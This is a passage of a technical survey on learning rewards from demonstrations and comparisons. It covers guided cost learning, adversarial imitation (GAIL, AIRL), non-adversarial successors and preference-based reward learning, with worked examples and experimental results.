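The cost therefore changes during a single run of policy learning, and the same trials are used to learn both the cost and the policy. This alternation turned out to be closely related to adversarial training. In step 4, the program fits a separate linear model of the dynamics for each time step to the latest trajectories, then computes the best controller for these models. A limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous controller keeps the new controller where the linear models are still accurate. The program minimizes expected cost minus entropy, which favors controllers that keep some variety in their behavior, and the ideal trajectory distribution is exp(−c)/Z.

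The samples come from many successive controllers, so q in the formula is the average of their densities. Finn and colleagues also had to add the demonstrations to the samples when they trained on small batches. Otherwise the network could lower the cost of the demonstrations without limit, while the estimate of Z, based on different trajectories, stayed the same. The density of a person's demonstrations is unknown, so Finn and colleagues estimated it by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the demonstrations.

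They checked these choices on a simulated point mass with a known true distribution, and the full algorithm came close to matching that distribution. Without the importance weights, the trajectories had about the right mean but far too much spread, and without the entropy term they had no spread at all.

A flexible network can explain a few dozen demonstrations in countless ways, and Finn and colleagues added two penalties to narrow the choice. The first applies to demonstrations and samples, and discourages sudden changes in the slope of the cost over time:

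Σ [(c(xₜ₊₁) − c(xₜ)) − (c(xₜ) − c(xₜ₋₁))]²

The second is for tasks that consist of reaching a goal, and is meant to make the cost fall steadily along a demonstration:

Σ [max(0, c(xₜ) − c(xₜ₋₁) − 1)]²

A cost that runs 5, 4, 3, 2 incurs neither penalty, while one that runs 5, 4, 6, 2 incurs 45 under the first penalty and 1 under the second. The printed formula for the second penalty does not penalize any rise of less than 1 per step, so it is looser than its description. In simulation, the first penalty helped in all four settings tested, and the second helped in three. Without the first penalty, a simulated arm never got a peg into its hole.

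### A plate and fifteen almonds

The physical tests used one seven-jointed arm of a PR2, a two-armed research robot. The program set the motor torques directly, 20 times a second for 5 seconds. People demonstrated the tasks by moving the arm by hand.

In the first task, the robot had to put a plate gently into a given slot of a dish rack, and it succeeded if the plate ended up in the right slot unbroken. A cost the researchers had written by hand produced a fast, aggressive motion that cracked a plate. In the second task, the robot had to pour almonds from one cup into another. It could find the target cup only by camera, using a few image points that another network had learned to track from pictures of the demonstrations. The researchers measured success as the share of 15 almonds that landed in the target cup, averaged over two cup positions.

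The baseline was relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, extended to use the same neural-network cost and penalties. Its samples came from a fixed controller fitted to the demonstrations.

| Task and form of the cost | Relative entropy method | Guided cost learning, its own policy | Guided cost learning, new policy trained on the learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
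| Almonds, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Almonds, cost without hidden layers | 0% | 0% | not tested |

Guided cost learning used 90 trials on the robot for the plate and between 75 and 130 for the almonds, about as many as the baseline or fewer. More trials would probably not have helped the baseline, since in simulation it generally did not improve with extra samples from the same distribution. The comparison is therefore a fairly good test of the benefit of improving the sampling policy alone, but it covers only two tasks and a few target positions.

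The method still needed a lot of human input. Finn and colleagues demonstrated the plate task 20 times and the pouring task 30 times, according to their appendix (the main text gives 25 to 30 for both). For the plate, they supplied the gripper's position relative to the correct slot, so the robot did not have to find out where the plate belonged. They also set the penalty on motor torque by hand. The cost network needed no list of features like the 290 for ball-in-a-cup, but its inputs were already compact and relevant. When they tried to learn a cost directly from image pixels, they failed because the problem was too underdetermined.

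The last column of the table is the best test of the reward because it shows whether a robot can use the learned cost to work out what to do at a new position. The robot could do this with the plate. With the almonds, a new policy trained on the learned cost landed about 5 of the 15, compared with nearly 13 when the robot kept learning the cost at the new position. Finn and colleagues concluded that the cost explained the demonstrations only locally, and that on hard tasks one can keep the learned policy and discard the cost.

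## Adversarial imitation and the choice to skip the reward, 2016 to the present

In the almond-pouring test, only the learned policy was worth keeping, not the learned cost function. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why a program should compute a cost at all if the aim is to act as the demonstrator does. Researchers often judged inverse methods only by the resulting behaviour. Learning the cost took a lot of computation, and the cost did not directly specify the robot's actions.

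### Matching the demonstrator's visits

The argument uses a policy's occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

If the user chooses a route through the courtyard with a single action at the gate, the user's occupancy measure is 0.1 for the short route, 0.8 for the paved route and 0.1 for the detour. A policy's expected total cost is the sum of ρ(s, a) c(s, a) over all states and actions. Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a program can search over either policies or occupancy measures.

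Ho and Ermon started from maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, allowed the cost to be any function of state and action, and added a penalty ψ(c) to discourage some costs. They proved that inferring a cost this way and then optimising it gives the policy that minimises

−H(π) + ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E)

Here H is the causal entropy, ρ_E is the demonstrator's occupancy measure, and ψ* measures the mismatch between the robot and the demonstrator. ψ* is the maximum, over all cost functions c, of the robot's expected cost minus the demonstrator's expected cost, minus the penalty ψ(c).

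If ψ is constant, any mismatch between the two occupancy measures lets some cost function make this difference arbitrarily large, so the two must be equal. The costs are then the Lagrange multipliers of the matching constraint, like the weights w in the 2008 derivation. Inferring a cost and optimising it is therefore an indirect way of matching occupancy measures.

An exact match isn't useful when demonstrations are few, because it forbids every action missing from the recordings. Abbeel and Ng's feature matching corresponds to a penalty on cost functions that is zero for weighted sums of the chosen features, with a weight vector of length at most 1, and infinite for all other cost functions. This restriction makes large problems manageable, but the robot may fail to imitate the person if the features cannot express the person's cost function.

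Ho and Ermon designed a penalty that allows any negative cost function and adapts to the demonstrations. With this penalty, the mismatch becomes

max over D of E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_E[log(1 − D(s, a))]

where E_π averages over the robot's steps and E_E over the demonstrator's. This is the objective of a classifier D, the discriminator, which takes a state and an action and outputs the probability that they came from the robot. Up to a constant, the maximum is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only when they are equal. Generative adversarial networks, a method from 2014, use the same objective to train one network to produce images that another cannot tell from real ones.

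Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) alternates between the two networks:

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Adjust the discriminator to raise its output on the robot's steps and lower it on the demonstrator's.
3. Use log D(s, a) as the cost of each step and improve the policy a little by reinforcement learning, with a limit on how far it may change.
4. Go back to step 1.

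The program needs no transition probabilities and never fully solves a forward problem. Suppose the robot in the courtyard starts by choosing each route a third of the time. The best discriminator outputs 0.77 for the short route and the detour, and 0.29 for the paved route. The corresponding costs are −0.26, −0.26 and −1.22, so the policy shifts towards the paved route, which has the lowest cost.

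### Scores by number of demonstrations

Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks. The demonstrators were policies they had trained on each task's true cost, and each demonstration contained about 50 steps. The table gives the average total reward on four of the tasks.

| Task | Demonstrations | Behaviour cloning | Feature matching | GAIL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
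| Half-cheetah | 4 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Half-cheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 502 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Hopper | 25 | 3,384 | 3,331 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Ant | 25 | 3,236 | −5,122 | 4,133 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 5,193 | 10,362 | 9,575 |

Cloning caught up on the hopper as the number of demonstrations grew, but it was still far behind with 240 demonstrations on the humanoid, which has 376 observed quantities and 17 motors. The performance of feature matching depended heavily on the task, and on the ant it did worse than random actions.

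Cloning beat GAIL on Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. With four demonstrations, cloning scored −11, against −4 for the demonstrator and −43 for random actions. GAIL scored −67, and adding a small entropy bonus improved this only to −32. With 18 demonstrations, cloning scored −4.8 and the best version of GAIL −5.0. Interaction may have helped much more on the walking tasks because a hopper that drifts falls over, while an arm that drifts a little can still reach the target.

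### Why the discriminator makes a poor reward

When the robot's occupancy measure equals the demonstrator's, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything. The cost in the courtyard is then −0.69 for every route. A new robot trained on this cost would not learn to prefer the paving to the lawn.

Before that point, the discriminator's output depends on the robot's current policy as much as on the person's wishes. If the robot overshoots and takes the paved route 95 per cent of the time, splitting the rest evenly, the cost is −0.61 for the paved route and −1.61 for the short one. The program now favours crossing the lawn, because the robot does it less often than the user does. These costs are corrections to one particular policy, like the weights in each round of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

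Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed that a different form of discriminator keeps the reward. A robot's program can usually compute q(τ), the probability density of a trajectory under its own controller, and can put that number into the discriminator instead of leaving the network to learn it:

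D(τ) = (exp(−c(τ)) / Z) / (exp(−c(τ)) / Z + q(τ))

In this version, D is the probability that the trajectory came from the demonstrator, and the program trains only the cost c and the constant Z. The discriminator is optimal when exp(−c)/Z equals the density of the demonstrations, whatever q is. In the courtyard, the program learns probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for the three routes, whether the robot takes the paved route a third of the time or 95 per cent. In both cases, the paved route's cost is log 8 = 2.08 lower than that of either other route, as in the maximum-entropy fit.

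Training this discriminator turns out to be guided cost learning, the method from the plate and almond experiments. Setting the derivative of the discriminator's loss with respect to Z to zero gives

Z = E[exp(−c(τ)) / (½ exp(−c(τ)) / Z + ½ q(τ))]

where the average runs over an equal mixture of demonstrations and robot trajectories. This is the importance-sampling estimate of the partition function in guided cost learning, except that the current model, instead of a separately fitted Gaussian, supplies the density of the demonstrations. With this Z, the gradient for the cost equals the gradient of the maximum-entropy likelihood. The controller's loss is

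E_q[log(1 − D) − log D] = E_q[c] − H(q) + log Z

which is expected cost minus entropy, plus a constant that the controller cannot affect.

Finn and colleagues also used the equivalence to explain why adversarial training might beat cloning even when a program can compute every probability it needs. Suppose the user passes the flower bed on the left half the time and on the right the other half. A cloned policy that can represent only a single bell curve of steering angles has to cover both sides, so its most probable path runs through the flowers. Adversarial training penalises paths the user never takes, so the same policy would settle on one side and lose some of the variety in the user's paths.

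### Separating the reward from the shaping

The equivalence was a theoretical result. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, implemented it and found that a discriminator for whole trajectories overfits and gives the policy a poor signal. On four benchmark tasks, it worked only on the simplest, a pendulum. They therefore classified single steps:

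D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

After successful training, f(s, a) is the log probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s. Under the maximum causal entropy model, this equals the advantage Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the value of the action and V(s) is the soft value of the state.

The advantage explains the demonstrations perfectly, but it doesn't carry over to a changed environment. Suppose the paving lies to the left of the gate and the lawn to the right, and the user turns left 90 per cent of the time. The learned reward is −0.11 for turning left and −2.30 for turning right. If the owner then swaps the paving and the lawn, a robot that maximises this reward still turns left, onto the grass, because the reward depends on the action and not on where it leads.

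Potential shaping causes the problem. When outcomes are certain, the advantage is the true reward plus the discounted change in value, r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). A function of state and action alone stores the value of the place where the action used to lead, and this value is wrong once the action leads somewhere else. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) gives the two parts separate networks:

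f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The network g represents the reward, and h represents the potential. The training loop is the same as GAIL's, except that the policy receives the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π. After training, the engineer discards h and trains a new policy on g in the new environment.

Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the value function plus a constant, if each action has a certain outcome, the true reward depends only on the state, and all the environment's states are linked. Two states are linked directly if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and indirectly if a chain of direct links connects them. The last condition fails for a robot that moves one square at every step on a chessboard, for ever, alternating between black and white squares. A bonus on black squares then adds the same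 amount whatever the robot does, so the bonus can't be inferred from its behaviour. If the robot can also stand still, the two colours are linked.

They also proved a converse. If the true reward depends only on the state, any learned reward that gives the right policy under all dynamics must also depend only on the state. The theory does not cover a person who cares about an action itself, such as a sharp turn that would jolt the cargo.

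### A changed maze and a damaged ant

In the first transfer test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze by going round a wall on the left during training and a wall on the right during the test. In the second, a four-legged, ant-like robot learned to run forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The demonstrators were again policies trained on the true reward. The scores are averages over five runs.

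| Method | Reward depends on | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-level discriminator | State and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Trajectory-level discriminator | State | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | State and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | State | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| GAIL's policy, moved unchanged | No reward | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | True reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

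With the state-only reward, the point found the new route, and the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. The ant scored less than half as much as one trained on the true reward. Every other method failed on both tests.

On ordinary imitation with 50 demonstrations, GAIL and AIRL did about equally well, scoring 1,359 and 1,239 on the intact ant, but AIRL used a reward on states and actions there. On the half-cheetah, AIRL with a state-only reward scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the state-action version and 1,811 for the demonstrator. The restriction that made transfer possible therefore roughly halved the score on a task without any transfer.

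The table shows how GAIL's finished policy performs in the new environment, not how a new policy trained on the discriminator would perform. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) ran that second test on Arctic ship routes, freezing the learned rewards, training new agents on them and testing the agents on held-out goals. The agents reached the goal 61.7 per cent of the time with GAIL's discriminator, 59.1 per cent with one version of AIRL and 8.9 per cent with random actions. A version closer to the original AIRL design did best, at 80.9 per cent with its state-only reward. The discriminator's results varied much more than those of the first AIRL version (±10.6 points against ±1.1), but it clearly contained usable information. The theoretical objection applies when training has converged perfectly, which seldom happens in practice.

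Reaching the goal was a lenient test. When a planner used the simpler AIRL reward to produce complete routes, the routes were about 12 to 14 times the correct length. Routes from maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning were 77 per cent of the correct length.

Demonstrations from several environments can also separate a reward from the dynamics. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program that chooses the environments where it requests demonstrations. With 100 random mazes available, 20 demonstrations in mazes the program chose were as useful as 100 in mazes taken in turn. The program often chose mazes with no way to the goal. A simulated demonstrator shut in an open area moves about at random, which reveals that it values every place it can reach equally. A human demonstrator would more likely stop and complain, so the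 reduction in demonstrations may be smaller with people.

### Instability, practice time and human demonstrators

GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of practice. Ho and Ermon ran 25 million steps for each walking task except the humanoid, which took 75 million. They said this was comparable to what the demonstrators had needed to learn from the true cost. The robot arm in the guided cost learning experiments received 20 commands per second, and at that rate 25 million steps would take two weeks nonstop. That arm learned to place its plate in 90 trials of 100 steps, although guided cost learning depended on simple local models of the dynamics.

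Ho and Ermon expected that starting from a cloned policy would speed up learning considerably. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, tried this and found little gain on most tasks. The cloned policy usually deteriorated soon after training began, because the discriminator and the network that estimates values both started random and pushed the policy in arbitrary directions. Reusing old experience helped much more, and three algorithms that do so needed far fewer steps than one that learns almost only from its latest trials.

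Orsini and colleagues put over 50 design choices for adversarial imitation into one program and trained more than 500,000 agents to compare them. They used ten simulated tasks, five with walking or running robots and five with a five-fingered hand. Normalising the inputs often mattered more than the choice of learning algorithm, and could help or harm depending on the task. In some cases the best learning rate for the discriminator was several hundred times lower than the policy's. Adversarial imitation with the wrong settings may fail entirely, and there is no reward to monitor that would show why.

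A seemingly minor choice of reward formula can give the robot a goal that isn't in the demonstrations. Let D be the probability that a step came from the demonstrator. The reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, so every extra step raises the robot's total, while log D is always negative, so every extra step lowers it. In the courtyard, a robot with the positive reward could gain by circling, and one with the negative reward could gain by ending the trip as fast as possible. On tasks that stop when the robot falls over or drops its pen, the positive reward scored much better. This advantage disappeared once the program also learned a reward for a special state that follows the end of each trial, because much of the apparent imitation had come from a bonus for staying upright.

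With synthetic demonstrators and the special end state in place, the AIRL reward log D − log(1 − D) did best on every task, but with human demonstrations −log(1 − D) did best. On the door-opening task, the program did better when it ignored the person's recorded actions and compared only the states. Orsini and colleagues concluded that tests with synthetic demonstrations alone may favour algorithms that do poorly with people. Their human data covered only two tasks, the door and a hammer, but the main experiments on GAIL and AIRL had no human data. They also found that building the policy's own probabilities into the discriminator, as AIRL does to keep its reward separate from the policy, significantly hurt performance.

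### Doing without the adversary

Adversarial training has no fixed target, because each change in the policy changes the best discriminator, and each change in the discriminator changes the best policy. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) describe such training as often unstable in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*. Some researchers have dropped adversarial training, while others keep it and add to the data. *SD2AIL* (2025), for example, generates extra demonstrations with a diffusion model, a network that produces data by removing noise step by step.

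*IQ-Learn* (2021) replaces the two networks with one, which estimates the soft value Q(s, a) from the maximum causal entropy recursion. Q determines the policy, as it does there, and also the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)]

For a fixed policy, each reward corresponds to exactly one Q, so the program can search over Q alone. Under the fitted courtyard weights, going from the gate to the corner has Q = −3.00 and the corner has V = −1.96. The difference is −1.04, the fitted reward for one minute. Q depends on the old environment's transitions, so a robot in a changed courtyard would have to recover the reward and then solve the forward problem again.

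In 2023, Gokul Swamy and colleagues made the forward problem easier by starting the robot's practice in states from the demonstrations. A robot that starts at the corner has to learn only the last stretch to the door, and doesn't have to discover by trial and error that the corner is a good place to be. The method requires a way to put the robot into any demonstrated state, which is easy in a simulator and laborious with a real cup of almonds. The robot also practises from the person's states instead of the ones it would reach by itself, so small errors can compound as they do in cloning.

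*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) returns to Abbeel and Ng's feature counts. Successor features are the expected feature totals from a given state and action onwards. The program changes the policy directly to bring its successor features closer to the demonstrator's. It needs no discriminator because the direction of the difference between their feature totals gives the reward that best separates them. Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm used the same fact, but solved a forward problem for each direction. The new method learns the features during training, so nobody has to list them by hand, but they may not be able to express the person's reward.

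These methods have gained stability by giving up an explicit reward or a separate policy. *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps both. The classic algorithms change the reward and then solve the whole forward problem, while the adversarial ones take a small policy step and leave the policy short of optimal. The 2026 algorithm also takes a small policy step, but then finds a smaller change to the reward for which the new policy is already optimal everywhere, so it does not have to solve the whole forward problem. The paper reports an aggregate score 2.4 times that of leading imitation methods on several difficult tasks, and a reward that a new policy can optimise from scratch.

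### When to infer a reward and when to clone

Recent tests don't show that inferred rewards have a general advantage over cloning. *Benchmark Summary*, the results page of the open-source library imitation, reports that cloning averaged 93 per cent of the demonstrator's score on five simulated tasks. Cloning reached 84 per cent on the ant and 100 per cent on the hopper, which leaves other methods little to gain there. It did much worse in the GAIL experiments, even with more than a few demonstrations. With 25 demonstrations, about 1,250 recorded steps, it scored 1,599 on a simulated two-legged walker, while the demonstrator scored 6,717.

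Interaction helps when demonstrations are scarce, practice is easy to run and small errors lead to disaster, as in the simulated walking tasks. GAIL is enough in those cases. An explicit reward is more useful when the robot's body or surroundings will change after training, since a policy cloned from the intact ant contains no information about crawling. The learned reward must still be free of shaping, and the evidence that AIRL achieves this comes from simulated demonstrators and small changes to the environment.

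Practice on physical robots is slow and a fall can be expensive, and researchers have mostly collected more demonstrations instead. Gammelli and colleagues describe a shift towards single models that turn sensor data into actions, including vision-language-action models, which take camera images and written instructions as input. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1, both released in 2025, learned mainly by predicting recorded actions, a large-scale form of behaviour cloning. They predict several actions at a time, so the worst-case results for smooth, single-step imitators do not cover them.

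Reinforcement learning has returned as a later stage of training. In 2025, Physical Intelligence trained π*0.6 first by behavior cloning and then on the robot's own attempts, using people's labels of success or failure as the reward.

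## From demonstrations to comparisons, 2011 to the present

A person can label a robot's attempts as successes or failures, as in the later training of π*0.6, without being able to do the task. Preference-based reward learning relies on the same ability to judge behaviour. A person compares two or more behaviours and picks the better one, and a program fits a reward to these choices.

### What demonstrations cannot supply

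Some people cannot demonstrate a task to a robot. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, mention people who lack the precision or timing or have a physical impairment, and people who perform the task well but struggle to guide a robot arm by hand or operate it remotely. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) adds that robots with many joints are especially hard to demonstrate on, and that people find it hard to put a number on how good a trajectory is. Some behaviour is beyond any demonstrator, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot.

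People may also not want a robot to act as they do. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile track with 14 tasks, such as changing lanes behind a slowing car. They later returned as passengers, and the simulated car repeated some of the tasks in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and, without their knowledge, their own. The researchers changed the scenery and the order of the tasks and smoothed the recordings so that students would not recognise their own driving.

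Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four test tasks, and the preferred style was on average significantly more defensive than how they drove. On each task, between 80 and 93 per cent preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but between 46 and 67 per cent were wrong about which style that was. The evidence is limited, because the difference was significant on only two of the four tasks, nearly all the students were under 25, and the simulator didn't move, which may have weakened their sense of speed. If the result holds, though, even a perfect method of inverse reinforcement learning would fail here, because it would recover people's rewards as drivers rather than as passengers.

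### A choice between two routes

The usual model of a comparison is the noisily rational model with only two options in the partition function. For trajectories A and B,

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this form for paired comparisons in 1952. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings determines the probability that one beats the other.

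Under the maximum-entropy weights for the courtyard, −1.04 per minute and −3.12 per crossing, the paved route has a reward of −3.12, and the short route and the detour have −5.20 each. A user choosing between only the paved route and the short one therefore picks the paved route with a probability of 8/9, or eight times as often as the short one. The ratio was the same in the ten demonstrations, because removing the detour from the options doesn't change the ratio between the other two.

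The smaller sum makes the fitting much easier. Computing Z for a demonstration requires a sweep over the map or a set of well-chosen samples, but for a comparison Z has only two terms. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient of the log probability of one answer is

(1 − P(chosen)) × (f(chosen) − f(rejected))

where f again stands for the feature counts. An answer that the model already expected hardly changes the weights, while a surprising one changes them a lot. No part of this calculation requires transition probabilities or a solution to the forward problem. A program has to solve the forward problem only afterwards, to find a good policy for the finished reward.

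Comparisons can also cover routes that the person would never take. For example, the weights (−1, −2) and (−1, −100) fit ten paved trips equally well. The robot can distinguish them by asking whether the user would prefer the short route or the detour if the paved route were closed. The detour avoids one crossing but takes three extra minutes, so a user with the weights (−1, −2) prefers the short route and one with (−1, −100) prefers the detour.

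The answer also helps in the second courtyard, where the path over the lawn saves four minutes. If the user chose to cross, one crossing is less bad than three extra minutes, so it is also less bad than four, and the robot should cross. If the user chose the detour, the answer shows only that a crossing is worse than three extra minutes, and the robot can ask about four. Such questions can't remove all ambiguity, because adding the same constant to every route's reward changes no answer.

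### The first preference-based learners

Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag published *Preference-Based Policy Learning* in 2011. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in related work from 2012 and 2014 the group asked people to compare whole trajectories and assumed that the reward was linear in hand-written features. The tasks were small, with at most four degrees of freedom or a few discrete states.

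Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli (2012) used short pieces of trajectories instead. They assumed that the person has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever piece comes closest to it, and they estimated that policy by Bayesian inference. Their program could start the system from any state, which made the pieces easy to compare. They generated the answers to these comparisons with a statistical model instead of asking people.

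In 2013 Ashesh Jain and colleagues had a robot arm propose motions and asked users to improve them slightly, for instance by moving one point on the path. The improved motion only had to be better than the proposal, not the best possible, so each change amounted to a comparison between the two.

### Questions that the robot designs

In these methods the data depend on which behaviours the program shows. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, made the choice of question part of the algorithm. They worked on simulated driving, with a reward that is a weighted sum of features. The program keeps a probability distribution over the weights w, starting from a uniform distribution over all lists of weights of length at most 1. After each answer, Bayes' theorem updates it:

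P(w | answers) ∝ P(w) × P(answer 1 | w) × P(answer 2 | w) × …

The resulting distribution is log-concave, meaning its logarithm never curves upwards. It therefore has a single peak, unlike many distributions over rewards in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, and a program can sample from it reliably.

The algorithm then looks for the question that removes the most volume, which is the total weight of the candidate rewards. An answer multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to that answer, so candidates that predicted a different answer lose most of their weight. With two possible answers, the guaranteed loss is largest when both are equally likely under the current weights. The algorithm finds such a question by optimising the cars' starting positions and controls directly, under the equations of motion, rather than by searching a library of recorded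 drives. It can therefore construct two drives that nobody has recorded but that a car could perform.

In the doctoral thesis that contains this work, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), Sadigh had a simulated user with known weights answer the questions. The five features covered staying on the road, staying in lane, keeping speed, keeping the heading and avoiding collisions. Sadigh measured the average cosine of the angle between the candidate weights and the true ones, which is 0 at the start and 1 when they point the same way. After 200 questions the estimates were close to the true weights. The method did significantly better than asking random questions and better than choosing from a fixed set of drives. The advantage over the fixed set disappeared when the programs could pick any difference in features without finding two drives that produce it. Constructing new drives therefore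 helps because the car's physics limits which differences two drives can produce.

The study with people was a weaker test. Each participant answered ten questions, and the program started from a reference distribution over weights instead of a uniform one. Participants preferred the drive produced by their learned weights to drives produced by altered weights. But most of them had very similar learned weights, which Sadigh attributed to the limits of the features and the simulator. Ten answers to two-way questions carry at most ten bits of information, so much of the learned reward must have come from the starting distribution. The study doesn't show that ten questions are enough to give a car a person's own driving style.

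Sadigh also used comparisons to check a reward learned from demonstrations. Suppose the learned reward rates the paved route 2.08 higher than the short one, but the user says the short one is better. The errors in the two values must then differ by more than 2.08. Many such answers give an estimate of how large the errors are, and a second program searches for human behaviour within that margin that would make the robot fail. Sadigh notes that the answers measure what people prefer, which may differ from what they would pursue when acting themselves. The two did differ for the students in the driving study.

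### Easy and hard questions

Choosing questions that remove the most volume from the space of possible rewards can lead to poor questions. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) reports that when a robot simply tries to minimise its uncertainty, its questions can be very hard for people to answer, which leads to wrong answers and indecision.

Suppose the robot considers two rewards equally likely. Under the first, with weights (−1, −2), a lawn crossing is as bad as 2 minutes, and under the second, with weights (−1, −4), it is as bad as 4. The robot can ask the user to compare two drives that differ only in which side of a lamp post they pass, the short route with the detour, or a day's work with three lawn crossings with one that takes nine extra minutes on the paving.

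| Question | P(first option) if a crossing costs 2 minutes | P(first option) if it costs 4 minutes | Volume removed | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right of the lamp post | 50% | 50% | half | 0 bits |
| Short route or detour | 73% | 27% | half | 0.16 bits |
| Three crossings or nine extra minutes | 95% | 5% | half | 0.72 bits |

All three questions remove the same volume, because in each case the program considers both answers equally likely. The lamp post question still teaches the robot nothing, since both candidates predict a coin toss. *Asking Easy Questions* replaces the volume with the information gain, which is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the reward:

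information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

The second term is large when the user would hesitate whatever the reward is, so the rule favours questions that a person with definite preferences can answer confidently. Such questions improve both the data and the user's experience.

Choosing each question after the last answer also makes the user wait while the next one is computed, and it prevents several people from answering at once. Biyik and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, choose a whole batch in advance. The individually best questions would often be near copies of one another, so the method uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets that makes sets of similar items unlikely. In their tests, the method needed only a few questions and little time to compute them.

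Other researchers have loosened the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* represents the reward by a Gaussian process, as Levine, Popovic and Koltun did for demonstrations, but fits it to comparisons and actively chooses which comparisons to ask for. It tests the method in simulations and a user study. *Learning Preferences* (2022), a doctoral thesis from the same line of work, applies comparisons to simulated cars, home robots and lower-body exoskeletons. Comparisons suit exoskeletons because the wearer can feel which of two gaits is better but cannot easily demonstrate either.

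### Hundreds of short clips

Christiano and colleagues replaced the features with a neural network and collected answers while the robot was still learning. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and reinforcement learning improves it under the current reward network.
2. The program picks pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a person says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared.
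3. The program refits the reward network to all the answers so far.

The network assigns a reward to each observation and action, and the sum of these rewards over a clip replaces R in the two-option formula. Training minimises the negative log probability of the person's answers. An answer of "equally good" counts as half a choice for each clip, and the program discards pairs the person could not compare.

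The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. Without this assumption, a user with the weights (−1, −100) would pick the short route over the paved one with a probability of e⁻⁹⁹, and one accidental click would count as overwhelming evidence against those weights. With it, the click has a probability of 5 per cent. The assumption does not account for systematic errors. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for such methods, uses the same two-option formula and warns that unmodelled biases in people's answers could lead to poor inference.

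The tests covered eight simulated robots and seven Atari games, with the true reward hidden from the program. The people answering were mostly contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task, and they took three to five seconds per answer. With 700 answers, the program nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward in the robot tasks. On the four-legged ant, human answers worked better than perfect synthetic ones, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright. Results on the Atari games, with 5,500 answers per game, were more mixed. On Q*bert, the program trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

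The researchers also taught behaviours for which no reward existed. A simulated one-legged hopper learned to do repeated backflips from 900 answers, which took less than an hour, and a half-cheetah learned to run on one leg from 800. The researchers gave these answers themselves, and each result with human answers on the standard tasks comes from a single run, so the figures are only a rough guide to how many answers a new user would need. All the robots were simulated. Answers covered less than 1 per cent of the robot's experience, but the robot still had to practise the rest, which would be slow on a physical machine.

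Removing parts of the method showed which ones mattered. Comparisons worked much better than numerical scores on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much. The network learned more per answer from clips than from single frames. Choosing the pairs on which several copies of the reward network disagreed most did worse on some tasks than choosing pairs at random. In Sadigh's driving tests, questions chosen by the program had clearly worked better than random ones, but the reward there had only five weights, and the program could represent its uncertainty about them accurately.

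Collecting all the answers at the start was the most harmful change. As a policy improves, it reaches situations that were missing from the early clips, where the reward network's estimates are unreliable. On Pong, a program trained only on early answers sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. The same method, with answers collected during training, was later used to train language models.

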